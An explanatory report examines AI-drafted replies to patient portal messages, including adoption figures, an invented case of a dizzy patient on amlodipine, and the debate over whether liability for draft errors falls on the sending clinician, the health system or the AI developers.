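# AI-drafted replies to patients: who is responsible, and whether human review works

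## How clinicians answer patients with AI drafts

A patient portal is the online service attached to a medical record, where patients read test results, ask for refills and write to the people who treat them. Since 2023, a growing number of American hospitals and clinics have installed software that uses a large language model (a program that generates text by predicting what is likely to come next) to draft replies to these messages. A clinician reads the draft, then edits, discards or sends it.

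An AI-drafted reply can contain a mistake that the clinician who sent it did not write or notice. People disagree about whether only the clinician is responsible for the mistake, or whether the health system that installed the tool and the companies that built it are responsible too. Which view is more persuasive depends partly on how clinicians use the drafts.

### Why health systems turned to drafting

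Nearly 90% of US health systems now offer a portal, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which covers 23 studies. The review also reports "a 157% increase" in portal messages due to the COVID-19 pandemic, which is almost certainly a misreading. *Assessing the impact of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Holmgren, Downing and colleagues, 2021) examined log data from 366 health systems that use Epic, the leading US hospital record software, and found that messages from patients rose *to* 157% of the prepandemic average, an increase of 57%. The American Medical Association's *Phone calls stable, but patient portal messages keep piling up* reports a similar rise in a separate dataset, from about 10 medical advice messages a week per primary care physician at the end of 2019 to 16 in March 2020, or 60%. Both *Inbox message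 prioritization and management approaches in primary care* and *Taming the In-Basket* repeat the larger figure.

The true increase has since reached the mistaken figure. AJMC's *Patient Portal Messages Outpace Office Visits* (2026) summarizes a June 2026 study in JAMA by Long and colleagues, who counted 0.99 patient-written messages per active patient per year in 2020 and 2.50 in 2025. That is a 153% increase, from a later baseline than Holmgren's. The messages added to existing work, since office visits grew by 17% over the same years and telephone encounters fell by only 6%. Fierce Healthcare's *Patient portal messages doubled since 2020, study finds* reports that Michal Mankowski, the senior investigator, told reporters his team had considered whether messaging would reduce office visits, and that this "seems it's not the case".

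In the Holmgren data, each additional patient message was associated with 2.32 more minutes in the record that day. *A Retrospective Analysis of Provider-to-Patient Secure Messages* found that physicians completed roughly a fifth of their replies outside 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. Sinsky, Shanafelt and Ripp (2022), in *The Electronic Health Record Inbox*, called the inbox an "after-hours second job" and linked it to burnout. The link is mostly correlational, and physicians with heavy inboxes tend to have heavy workloads in general, but health system managers still wanted relief.

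They also tried dedicated administrative teams, software that sorts messages by urgency, and new billing codes for online visits, according to Hu and colleagues. But one physician interviewed for *Qualitative Verification of Machine Learning-Based Burnout Predictors in Primary Care Physicians* said that medical assistants often lack the training to triage messages, so most messages still end up "on the physician's plate." A tool that promised to reduce the time spent writing replies was therefore appealing.

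### From a public forum to the medical record

Interest in AI drafts grew in 2023, when Ayers and colleagues compared a chatbot's answers with physicians' answers to health questions on a public internet forum. Hu and colleagues cite work of this kind as evidence that such models can reply in a more empathetic tone than physicians. But answering strangers on a forum is a different task from answering a known patient with a long medical record, and comparing chatbots with physicians does not show how well physicians correct a chatbot's answers.

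Pilots inside medical records followed quickly. Of the 23 studies in the review, seven took place in live record systems. The other 16 used simulated settings, with hypothetical questions or old messages stripped of identifying details. All seven live studies used Epic's software with OpenAI's GPT-4, so the evidence on real use relies heavily on one vendor's product and one generation of model. One of the seven, by Garcia and colleagues (2024), covered 162 clinicians in primary care and gastroenterology. Another, by English and colleagues (2024), generated 21,323 drafts.

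The newest national estimate is that 42% of US hospitals use AI to generate portal messages, based on a survey of 2,203 hospitals conducted between April and October 2025 (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). In the same survey, 61% of hospitals used any generative AI integrated with the electronic health record, up from 31.5% a year earlier (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025, *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*). The 42% is a share of hospitals, not of clinicians or messages, and the survey item does not specify that a person reviews the text.

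Physicians report lower use. In the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and February, 19% said they use AI to draft portal replies, up from 9% in 2024. The two surveys are compatible, since a hospital can turn on a tool that most of its staff don't use. For example, according to an undated article from WashU IT, the technology office of Washington University in St. Louis, clinicians there and at its partner BJC HealthCare receive more than 5 million messages a year, while the tool creates "thousands" of drafts each month. If "thousands" meant 9,000, drafts would cover about 2% of messages.

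AI drafting is also spreading to related tasks. Memorial Hermann (2026), a health system in Houston, announced in September that its clinicians were using Epic's tool to draft comments on laboratory and imaging results. In June, an editorial accompanying the JAMA study had called for evaluation of the effects on care quality, patient trust and workload before widespread adoption, but two in five hospitals had already adopted AI drafting by then, according to the survey figures.

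### One message, from arrival to log

Suppose that a woman of 74 writes to her physician at nine in the evening. She started a new blood-pressure drug, amlodipine, three weeks ago, and now feels dizzy whenever she stands up. Should she stop taking it? (The patient, her chart and the draft are invented. The steps follow published accounts of Epic's tool, and details will differ between health systems.)

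**Arrival.** Her message arrives in the in-basket, the inbox built into the medical record. Some clinics pool messages among staff, so the first person to open hers may be a nurse or medical assistant who has never met her. The reviewer sees only what she wrote, and she didn't mention that she nearly fell on the stairs.

**Selection of chart data.** The software gathers material for the model from what WashU IT calls "relevant parts of the medical record", so somebody has decided in advance what counts as relevant. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports better drafts when the model received the most recent "assessment and plan", the part of a visit note where the clinician records what is wrong and what to do about it. For the dizzy patient, suppose the software selects her medication list and her last assessment and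 plan. It omits a letter, scanned in last week, from a heart clinic that put her on a diuretic, a drug that can also lower blood pressure.

Her physician could open that letter himself, but he may not be able to tell whether the model received it. Hu and colleagues illustrate a typical screen, with the patient's message at the top left and the draft underneath. Their description doesn't mention a list of the chart entries used for the draft.

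The software combines the message and the chart data with standing instructions, such as to write in plain language and avoid making a new diagnosis. Engineers call this combination a prompt. In a pilot by Yan and colleagues (2024), summarized in the Hu review, a team refined the instructions on 116 messages from five physicians' inboxes and checked them on 200 more before wider use. Most of the clinicians who later used the tool did not help write the instructions, and a physician answering messages at night would have little reason to think about them.

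The model drafts a short, courteous reply that expresses sympathy for the patient's dizziness and explains that it is a known side effect of amlodipine and often improves. The reply advises her not to stop the drug without speaking to the office, to stand up slowly, and to book an appointment. Each statement is reasonable on its own, but the draft contains no question about falls or fainting, no request for a blood-pressure reading, and no mention of the diuretic. It reads as complete, and nothing in it shows the physician that the diuretic has been left out. To notice the omission, he would have to know about the letter already or go and look for it.

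The clinician can click "Start with Draft" or "Start Blank Reply". He may well have read the draft by then, since it sits directly below the message. If so, his reply may follow the draft's outline even if he starts from a blank page. Psychologists call this influence of a first version on the final one *anchoring*.

A clinician who starts from the draft can change anything in it, and a person is "in the loop" however small the edit. A hurried reviewer might only shorten the greeting, while a careful one might open the medication history, find the heart clinic's letter, delete the line about dizziness improving, ask whether the patient has fallen, and arrange a blood-pressure check for the next morning.

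The tool does not send replies by itself. "There is no automation without clinician approval," said an administrator quoted by WashU IT. The patient receives a message from her physician but cannot see which sentences he wrote. The health system's policy determines whether she is told that software was involved.

Researchers in the pilots used system logs to track which button clinicians pressed, how long they spent reading and replying, and whether they gave the draft a thumbs up or down. Afshar and colleagues (2024) also calculated the edit distance, roughly the number of single-character changes between the draft and the sent reply. None of these measures shows whether the clinician compared the draft with the chart. An unedited reply sent after 40 seconds could be a correct draft that the clinician checked against what they already knew about the patient, or a faulty one that they skimmed.

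### Who controls what

Five parties contribute to that reply, with very unequal control over it. The patient controls little beyond her question. The reviewer decides the final text, and can open the chart, call the patient or ignore the draft. But he usually has no say over which model produced the draft, which chart data went into it, or how many other messages are waiting.

The health system largely sets those conditions. Its managers decide whether to install the tool, which staff and kinds of message it covers, what training reviewers get, and how much time is scheduled for the inbox. They can also adjust the prompt, set the policy on telling patients about the use of AI, and decide whether anyone checks the logs for errors.

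The health system relies on two kinds of developer. The first is the record-software vendor (Epic, in all the live pilots that Hu and colleagues reviewed), which designs the screen, labels the buttons and builds the connection that sends chart data to the model. According to Richwine and colleagues, 77% of hospitals that use AI for portal messages rely solely on their record vendor's tool, so a weakness in one vendor's design could affect hundreds of hospitals at once.

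The model developer, OpenAI in those pilots, trains the model and determines its general tendencies, including how often it confidently states something false. It also sets the terms of use. Ruprecht reports in the CNN article *5 ways your doctor may be using AI chatbots* that OpenAI's policies forbid using its services for "tailored advice" without consulting a licensed health professional. In effect, these terms rely on the same human review whose reliability is in doubt. Ruprecht also describes doctors who use chatbots that their employers have not approved. A clinician who pasted a patient's message into one of those would be working without the health system's prompt or log.

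### The terms of the debate

Three rates describe how well the arrangement works. The *draft error rate* is the share of drafts that contain a wrong statement or a harmful omission before editing. The reply about amlodipine would count because of its omission. The *miss rate* is the share of those erroneous drafts that are sent with the error still in them. The third rate is the share of all drafts that reach a patient with an error still in them, which is the product of the first two.

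The *use rate* is the share of replies, or of drafts shown, in which the clinician starts from the draft. Studies differ on the denominator, but in the early pilots the average was usually 20% or less. The use rate affects safety as well as convenience. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 drafts, 50 contain errors, and clinicians start from one draft in five regardless of quality. They would therefore use only 10 of the erroneous drafts. If they corrected half of those, 5 of the 50 errors would reach patients, a miss rate of 10%. In an experiment that required participants to start from every draft, equally attentive reviewers would have a miss rate of 50%. This difference is a reason for caution when comparing laboratory results with live ones.

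*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. It differs from carelessness because a clinician who is careful with their own writing may still check a fluent draft too little.

In law, the *standard of care* is what a reasonably careful clinician would have done in the same circumstances, and falling below it is negligence. In the example, a court would ask whether such a clinician would have looked for other drugs before reassuring a dizzy 74-year-old patient. *Product liability* is a maker's legal responsibility for harm caused by a defective product. Here the court would ask whether software that passes along a medication list but leaves out last week's letter is defective or merely limited.

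## The case that the clinician who sends the reply is responsible

On this view, the clinician who sends a reply is responsible for it, whoever or whatever drafted it. Physicians already sign letters typed by assistants and notes drafted by trainees, and they are responsible for the contents. *Response to Sun and Colleagues*, a commentary on AI-written clinical documents, applies the same rule to language models, holding clinicians as accountable for the documents they "review, edit, and approve" as for those they write without AI.

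The argument rests on what the sender knows and can do. The dizzy 74-year-old's physician has examined her, can open the heart clinic's letter, and can call her if her message leaves him unsure. No engineer at Epic or OpenAI can do any of this. He can also discard the draft with one click, and he holds a license that a state board can suspend. If someone has both the knowledge and the power to stop a harmful message, it seems fair to expect them to do so.

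Holding the sender responsible also benefits the patient. If the reply harms her, she needs somebody to question, complain about and, if necessary, sue. If a physician, a hospital and two companies share the responsibility, each can blame the others. If the sender is responsible, she can identify that person from the name at the bottom of the message. California's disclosure law relies on a similar idea, since it exempts AI-written messages that a licensed provider has reviewed.

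Most legal experts also hold the human professional responsible for the final decision when AI only assists, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*. Many clinicians agree. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study, trainee general practitioners in Germany strongly agreed that they could not transfer medical responsibility to a language model, and that "The LLM said so" does not justify a decision. Most participants in a British interview study, *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, also thought that clinicians should bear ultimate responsibility. But one doctor in that study acknowledged signing the orders and asked "how much of that blame falls on the developers?"

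### Whether responsibility makes reviewers more careful

Supporters also argue that a reviewer who can pass on the blame for an error has less reason to look for it. The German trainees gave some support to this worry. They described relief when a model backed their decision, and some feared that AI assistance would make them feel less responsible.

Psychologists have tested the idea outside medicine, with mixed results. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) tested whether accountability reduces automation bias in two groups and, as the title indicates, found that it does. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates identified targets in a simulated combat task with an automated aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less reliable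 aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among participants the researchers held accountable.

Professional pilots responded differently. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues varied how accountable pilots were for their performance on simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. This had no significant effect, but pilots who already felt accountable checked more. The researchers found this link only in a later analysis, so it may simply reflect that conscientious pilots both feel more responsible and check more.

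A court or an employer can assign responsibility to a physician, but the pilots' results suggest that doing so may have little added effect on professionals who already have a sense of duty. None of these experiments involved clinicians clearing an inbox, so the incentive argument is plausible but unproven for AI-drafted replies.

### A negligence claim over one reply

Suppose the physician shortens the greeting and sends the rest of the draft about amlodipine unchanged. Four days later, the woman stands up, faints and breaks her hip. To win a negligence claim, she would need to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same framework for malpractice in the United States and Germany.

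**Duty** is the easy part. She is his patient, and he answered her medical question.

The two sides would argue most over **breach**, but neither side's argument would depend on who wrote the first draft. Her lawyers would call an expert to testify that when a 74-year-old woman who has just started a blood-pressure drug reports dizziness on standing, a physician should ask about falls and check her other medicines. His lawyers might answer that the diuretic appeared only in a scanned letter, and that many careful physicians would not have looked for it.

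**Causation** has two parts, which Nguyen, Xu and colleagues taught to mock jurors in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026). The first is the "but-for" test, which is whether she would still have fallen if he had replied carefully. A careful reply would have arranged a blood-pressure check for the next morning, which would probably have revealed the diuretic three days before the fall. If she had fallen on her way to bed that night, before any reply could have reached her, the claim would fail however careless the reply was. The second part is foreseeability, and a fall is an obvious risk of dizziness.

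**Damage** means an actual injury or loss. If the patient had only felt dizzy for another week, she would have little to sue for. Negligence law therefore applies to only a fraction of poor replies, which weakens the incentive it gives clinicians to check every message.

The patient's own conduct can also matter. She did not mention that she had nearly fallen on the stairs, and the defense might argue that she should have. Suppose her loss is $100,000 and the jury assigns her 10% of the fault. She would recover $90,000 under comparative negligence, but nothing under contributory negligence, an older rule that some states keep.

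"The AI wrote it" is a weak defense to such a claim. An AI system is not a legal person, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, so a court cannot assign fault to it. Her complaint is also that the physician sent the message without checking it adequately, and he did that himself. The defense could even hurt him by prompting questions about what he did to verify the text. Record systems generally log which parts of a chart a user opens, and he would have to explain why he never opened the letter.

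He could make a better argument that a reasonably careful physician would have relied on this draft. This is a claim about the standard of care, and the law on it is unsettled. In a Stanford policy brief, Guha and Mello reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI and other software, both inside and outside health care. Judges therefore have few precedents, and even fewer that involve anything like a drafted message.

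Refusing to use AI could also become a breach. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a transitional period in which using medical AI is not yet customary and failing to use it is not yet negligent. That description still fits portal messages. Most physicians write their replies without AI, so one who ignores the button is following common practice. A claim would be more plausible if the draft had told the woman to seek urgent care if she fainted and the physician had deleted that line to save space, because he would have rejected correct advice.

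Etkin and Joralemon (2026) argue in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* that ordinary malpractice law may also come to require clinicians to ask patients whether they have taken prescribing advice from a chatbot. The careful reply to the dizzy patient would then need to include that question.

### What professional bodies expect

The clearest official statement comes from the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license and discipline American physicians. Its *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) calls the physician "ultimately responsible" when AI is used and says physicians should answer for "any harms" that result. It also says physicians should be able to give a rationale for any AI recommendation they follow, and that following one without a rationale "may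 not be within the standard of care", even if the patient does well.

Taken literally, "any harms" covers more than negligence law, which makes physicians pay only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. But the FSMB qualifies the statement by saying it expects a board's scrutiny to increase as a tool's function comes closer to the practice of medicine. Drafted replies are hard to place on that scale because the same tool can draft a note about parking and advice about a blood-pressure drug.

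In its guidance, FSMB also asks physicians who depart from an AI recommendation to document why. Applying this to portal drafts would be a burden, because clinicians in the early pilots usually ignored at least four drafts in five, and explaining each refusal could take longer than writing the reply. FSMB was probably thinking of diagnostic and treatment tools, but it did not exclude drafts.

FSMB emphasizes physicians partly because state boards, as its guidance acknowledges, regulate licensed physicians and not the tools they use. A board can discipline a physician who sends a bad reply, but it has no power over Epic. FSMB does recommend that hospitals give physicians training and performance reports on the tools they select, so even guidance that holds the sender responsible assumes that hospitals will do their part.

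In June 2026, the American Medical Association's House of Delegates adopted policies under which AI should be an assistive tool. In the AMA's announcement, its chief executive, John Whyte, called for "meaningful physician oversight." According to Pierce, in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, AI tools must "be used at the direction of the treating physician" and be subject to appropriate regulations, including those on liability. Neither provision makes the physician alone liable for an error, and the AMA took up liability in a separate policy in November. Still, the June policies make it harder for physicians to disclaim responsibility for a particular message, because their profession has insisted on having the final say over AI.

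Japan's health ministry took a similar position in a 2018 notification, which treated AI as a tool and left final responsibility for diagnosis with the physician. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* describes the notification and questions whether that simple framing is still adequate now that AI has more influence on clinical work.

*Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol, who reports that the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, has received referrals about doctors' misuse of AI. He also reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. This account is second-hand and does not mention drafted messages, but a referral to the Council concerns the doctor's conduct, regardless of what the developer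 did.

### How mock jurors judge physicians who use AI

Few malpractice cases reach a verdict, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge hypothetical cases. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer recruited about 2,000 American adults in March 2020 and analyzed 1,356 responses. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose physician received a chemotherapy dose recommendation from an AI system. The system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, the physician either accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment always harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

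Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians' views are relevant because German courts rely heavily on judge-appointed medical experts. A higher rating means the decision seemed more reasonable, and so less likely to lead to liability.

| Physician's decision | US adults, 2020 (Tobia and colleagues) | US adults, 2023 (Tacconelli and colleagues) | German physicians, 2023–24 (Tacconelli and colleagues) |
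|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts standard advice | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Accepts nonstandard advice | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07* |
| Rejects nonstandard advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |
| Rejects standard advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |

*The article prints 60.07, evidently a misprint on a seven-point scale.

In all three samples, physicians who rejected standard advice received the lowest ratings. Physicians who accepted it were rated well, even though the advice turned out to be wrong for the patient. Americans' preference for accepting standard advice shrank from 1.9 points in 2020 to 0.7 in 2023. The two surveys used different recruitment panels and slightly different wording, so the drop may not reflect a change in public opinion.

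Radiology experiments show a similar penalty for disagreeing with AI. In a study by Bernstein and colleagues, more than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that in the brain-bleed case, about 56% of participants sided with the patient when no AI was involved. When the AI had also missed the bleed, 50% did, not a significant difference. When the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed, the share rose to nearly three-quarters.

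Error rates changed these judgments. Some participants who read that the AI had also missed the bleed were told its false omission rate, the share of its "nothing found" results that are wrong. Xi and Shroff (2025), in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, give that rate as 1%. Only about a third of these participants sided with the patient. Bernstein attributes the effect of error rates to people learning that AI is imperfect. In this condition, it seems at least as likely that participants thought the bleed must have been hard to see if a system that is so rarely wrong also missed it. By the same logic, evidence that a tool's drafts are usually right might help a physician who relied on a faulty one.

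The order in which the clinician and the AI work also affects whether people hold the clinician responsible. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment with 282 people, in which an AI flagged a scan as abnormal and the radiologist wrongly overruled it. Nearly 75% of participants found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan only after the AI did, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after. Physicians using drafts would find it hard to show that they had formed their own view first, because the draft usually appears directly below the patient's message.

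These findings complicate the argument that holding the sender responsible will make physicians check and correct drafts for fear of a lawsuit. If jurors punish a mistaken disagreement with AI more than a mistaken agreement, that fear may encourage physicians to leave drafts alone. *Explainability matters* (2025) similarly concludes from legal analysis that following the machine appears to be the safer way to limit one's own liability.

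These results may not apply directly to AI-drafted replies. Tobia and colleagues told participants that the dosing tool had all the relevant regulatory approvals, and a jury may see a reply generator as less authoritative. Participants also did not hear from expert witnesses, who might judge a colleague more harshly for relying on AI. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, 276 clinicians rated the clinical skill of a fictional physician on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 5.93 when the physician used no generative AI, 4.99 when the physician used it to verify a decision, and 3.79 when it was the main basis for the decision.

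### The comparison with lawyers

Courts have already held lawyers responsible for AI-generated text in documents they sign. In September 2025, in *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $10,000 because 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. He had used ChatGPT to improve his writing and said he had not known that it could invent material. The court rejected this excuse and held that lawyers must personally read and verify every citation they file, whatever its source.

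The case supports the sender view in one respect: a professional who signs a document vouches for it, and ignorance of how the software works is no defense. But the lawyer's task was much easier than the physician's. The lawyer could have looked up each case in a legal database and found within minutes whether the quotation was there. Every sentence in the draft about amlodipine was reasonable, but the draft omitted a drug and a necessary question, and the physician had no database that listed what the reply should have contained.

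Reviewers can miss even easily checked errors. The court in *Noland* declined to award legal fees to the other side, partly because the opposing lawyers had also missed the fabrications. Those lawyers had good reason to look for weaknesses in the brief.

Adding citations to medical drafts could make reviewers less critical. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions with and without a language model's advice. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the advice. But when physicians had been right on their own and the model was wrong, they kept their answer 92% of the time if the advice had no supporting citation and only 35% of the time if it had one.

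### Responsibility for errors that are hard to see

The main objection to holding the sender responsible is that doing so assumes the sender had a real chance of detecting the error. The learned intermediary doctrine in American drug law rests on a similar assumption. Under it, a drug maker's duty is to warn the prescribing physician, who is expected to understand the risks and protect the patient. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, an article on liability for generative AI, argues that the doctrine fits language models badly. A physician knows more than the manufacturer about how a drug may affect a particular patient, but is worse placed than a model's developer to detect, under realistic working conditions, that the model's fluent account is false.

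The time needed for checking makes the problem worse. In the earlier hypothetical, clinicians use 200 of 1,000 drafts, and 10 of those 200 contain errors. If a proper look at the chart takes two extra minutes, checking all 200 would take nearly seven hours and find at most 10 with errors. That may be worth it if one of the errors would have led to a broken hip. But a physician who is held responsible without being given scheduled time for the inbox will probably skim.

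People may also blame someone for reasons unrelated to what that person could have prevented. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to divide fault in four invented cases of harm involving generative AI, none of them about a physician's reply to a patient. Of the participants, 36% assigned some fault to the AI system itself. After being told that an AI system cannot bear legal fault, these participants often moved some of it to the person using the AI or to the victim, and not only to the company that deployed it. This happened in 27% to 73% of cases, depending on the method of calculation. The researchers connect this to what Elish calls the "moral crumple zone", in which the human nearest to a machine takes too much of the blame for its failures.

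Supporters of the sender view have a good reply on fairness. Negligence law can hold senders responsible for careless review without blaming them for errors that careful review would not have found. If a reasonably careful physician would have missed the diuretic, this physician did not breach his duty and should win the case.

But this answer limits how much the sender's responsibility can help patients. The sender owes nothing for errors that a careful physician would miss, so the woman with the broken hip could have a serious injury and no claim against the one person she was supposed to be able to hold responsible. The incentive to prevent such errors would also fall on someone who can do little to prevent them. Her physician can correct the reply about amlodipine, but he cannot make the software include scanned letters when it drafts the next one.

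## The case that health systems and developers should share responsibility

Advocates of shared responsibility argue that if a company or hospital can prevent an error and the physician can't, the law should give the company or hospital a reason to prevent it. For example, only the record vendor and the health system can make the software read scanned letters.

The argument for sharing responsibility is that developers and health systems control how the tool is built and used. Developers choose and test the model, and health systems control the chart data, the workload and whether clinicians must use the tool. Each of these choices affects thousands of replies, while the reviewer controls one reply at a time.

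Many legal economists would place liability on the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost, whom they call the "cheapest cost avoider". Suppose a health system's clinicians use 10,000 drafts a month and checking each one for unread letters takes two minutes, or about 333 hours a month in total. If engineers could make the software include the letters with 500 hours of work, the change would save clinicians more time than that in less than two months. But the same reasoning would place liability on the reviewer when a draft gets the patient's drug wrong and the right name is on the same screen, since the reviewer can fix that in seconds. The argument from control therefore supports sharing responsibility according to the type of error, and doesn't give physicians a general excuse.

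Health systems are also better placed than individual physicians to detect recurring errors. If one draft in 500 fails to account for a diuretic, a physician who uses five drafts a week will see the error about once every two years and will probably take it for a fluke. A health system that uses 10,000 drafts a month will have about 20 such cases in its logs each month, but will find them only if someone reviews the logs.

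The American Medical Association (AMA) has adopted similar reasoning. Under its October 2026 framework, providers should assign accountability according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm, Kallur reports in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. The framework is not binding, and the AMA wrote it for agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, so a tool that only drafts text is a borderline case. But Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former AMA president, had earlier made the general point in an interview with TechNation, saying that placing all the liability for an algorithm's output on the end user "seems misguided."

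### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gave this worry its best-known name in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over what happened takes the blame, which protects the automated system and the organizations behind it.

Two of her cases are the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. At Three Mile Island, a light on the control panel indicated only that the system had sent a valve the signal to close. The operators thought it meant the valve was closed, but the valve had stuck open. On the Air France flight, ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew had less than five minutes to understand a situation that the automation had handled until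 then.

A physician reviewing a draft has much more freedom than that flight crew because he can ignore the draft, as clinicians in the early trials of drafting tools usually did. If he presses "Start Blank Reply", he is in roughly the same position as before the health system bought the tool. If a physician sends a draft without reading it and it contains an obvious mistake, blaming him is fair, and the crumple zone is the wrong description.

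The comparison fits better when the error is an omission. Like the light at Three Mile Island, the draft about amlodipine appears to reflect the whole situation but reflects only part of it. The physician can reject the draft but has no sign that he should. He is also less free to reject it if the health system schedules his day on the assumption that drafts save time, because he then lacks the time to write a reply from scratch. Elish's idea is therefore most useful as a test of a particular workplace. The more a health system removes the time, information or permission needed to reject drafts, the more of the system's blame the reviewer takes.

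### The AMA's policy of November 2026

The AMA's House of Delegates adopted a liability policy on November 9, 2026. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the association now wants federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended. If a hospital, insurer or technology vendor requires the use of a specific product and that product causes a harmful error, the policy would make that organization responsible. The AMA also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

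NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* adds that the policy would protect physicians who decline to use a tool or follow its recommendation. That would address the penalty for disagreeing with AI found in the mock-jury studies.

Much of this predates the November vote. Nashville Medical News described an earlier AMA policy under which whoever mandates the use of an AI system "must be assigned all applicable liability." A few weeks before the vote, the AMA also published a liability framework and issue brief. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that the brief gives distinct responsibilities to physicians as well as to developers and healthcare organizations.

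For drafted replies, "used as intended" is hard to define. Vendors intend a clinician to review each draft, so a physician who sends drafts unread would get no protection. But if "review" only means having the draft on the screen before pressing send, the law would protect physicians who skim, and if it means checking every claim against the chart, almost nobody would qualify. A legislature would have to define adequate review, and its definition would probably end up close to the existing standard of care.

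### Whose interests the proposals serve

One objection is that the AMA represents physicians and has proposed that others should pay. The AMA's record partly supports this objection. Imaging Technology News reported that an earlier set of AMA principles called for limits on physicians' liability for using AI. In a document on AI principles, the AMA says it opposed a federal proposal on discrimination by clinical algorithms, which it called a "sweeping liability proposal." The final rule requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce such discrimination. In the AMA's 2026 survey of physicians, clear liability frameworks ranked highest among the regulatory actions that would build trust in AI (AMA, 2026).

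The policy is also hard to reconcile with the AMA's position in June that physicians should have the final say over AI. Medical Economics reported that even at a panel on the AMA's views, one speaker, Curtis, said physicians using AI "should understand they are ultimately responsible for patient outcomes."

The other groups' proposals are just as convenient for their members. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the systems perform, because they say flaws in a "black box" are hard for a hospital to find. That is reasonable for the model itself, but the hospital chose the chart data and holds the logs of what clinicians did with the drafts, and a developer can't monitor a workload it doesn't see. AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, wants the Food and Drug Administration to keep its current methods for evaluating generative AI devices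 and to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

The argument from control would hold whatever the AMA's motives for making it. The policy's effect on the patient is a more serious problem. If a law protected the physician before claims against developers had become workable, the woman with the broken hip would lose the defendant she could most easily sue and gain one she might be unable to beat. Compulsory insurance would ensure that the developer could pay if she won, but it wouldn't improve her chances of winning.

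### Claims against the health system

The patient has two ways to hold the health system liable. The simpler is *respondeat superior*, which makes employers liable for negligence by employees doing their jobs. If a physician, nurse or medical assistant was negligent in sending the reply, the health system owes the damages too, and the patient doesn't have to show that managers did anything wrong. The rule usually does not cover independent contractors, although courts make exceptions when a hospital presented the physician as its own.

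This route is useful because it moves the cost to an organization that can improve the tool. But it requires the employee to have been negligent, so it fails if a careful physician would also have missed the diuretic.

A claim for the health system's own negligence can fill that gap. American courts have recognized such claims since *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital*, a 1965 Illinois case. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court said a hospital's duties include keeping safe and adequate equipment, overseeing the people who practice there, and adopting and enforcing adequate rules. Not every state accepts the doctrine in this form.

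The patient's lawyers would ask whether the health system tested the tool on its own messages before installing it, whether anyone had complained about missing letters, and how managers responded. Local testing matters because a vendor's figures may not hold elsewhere. *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Cognizant, gives the example of Epic's model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In one external validation study, the model missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis.

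She would have difficulty showing what a reasonable health system does. Hospitals have used drafting tools for only about three years and have little settled practice for monitoring them. An expert could say that checking a sample of sent replies is obviously sensible, and the defense could answer that few hospitals do it. Evidence that the hospital ignored complaints would make her case much stronger, because it would show that the hospital knew about the problem.

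### Claims against the developer

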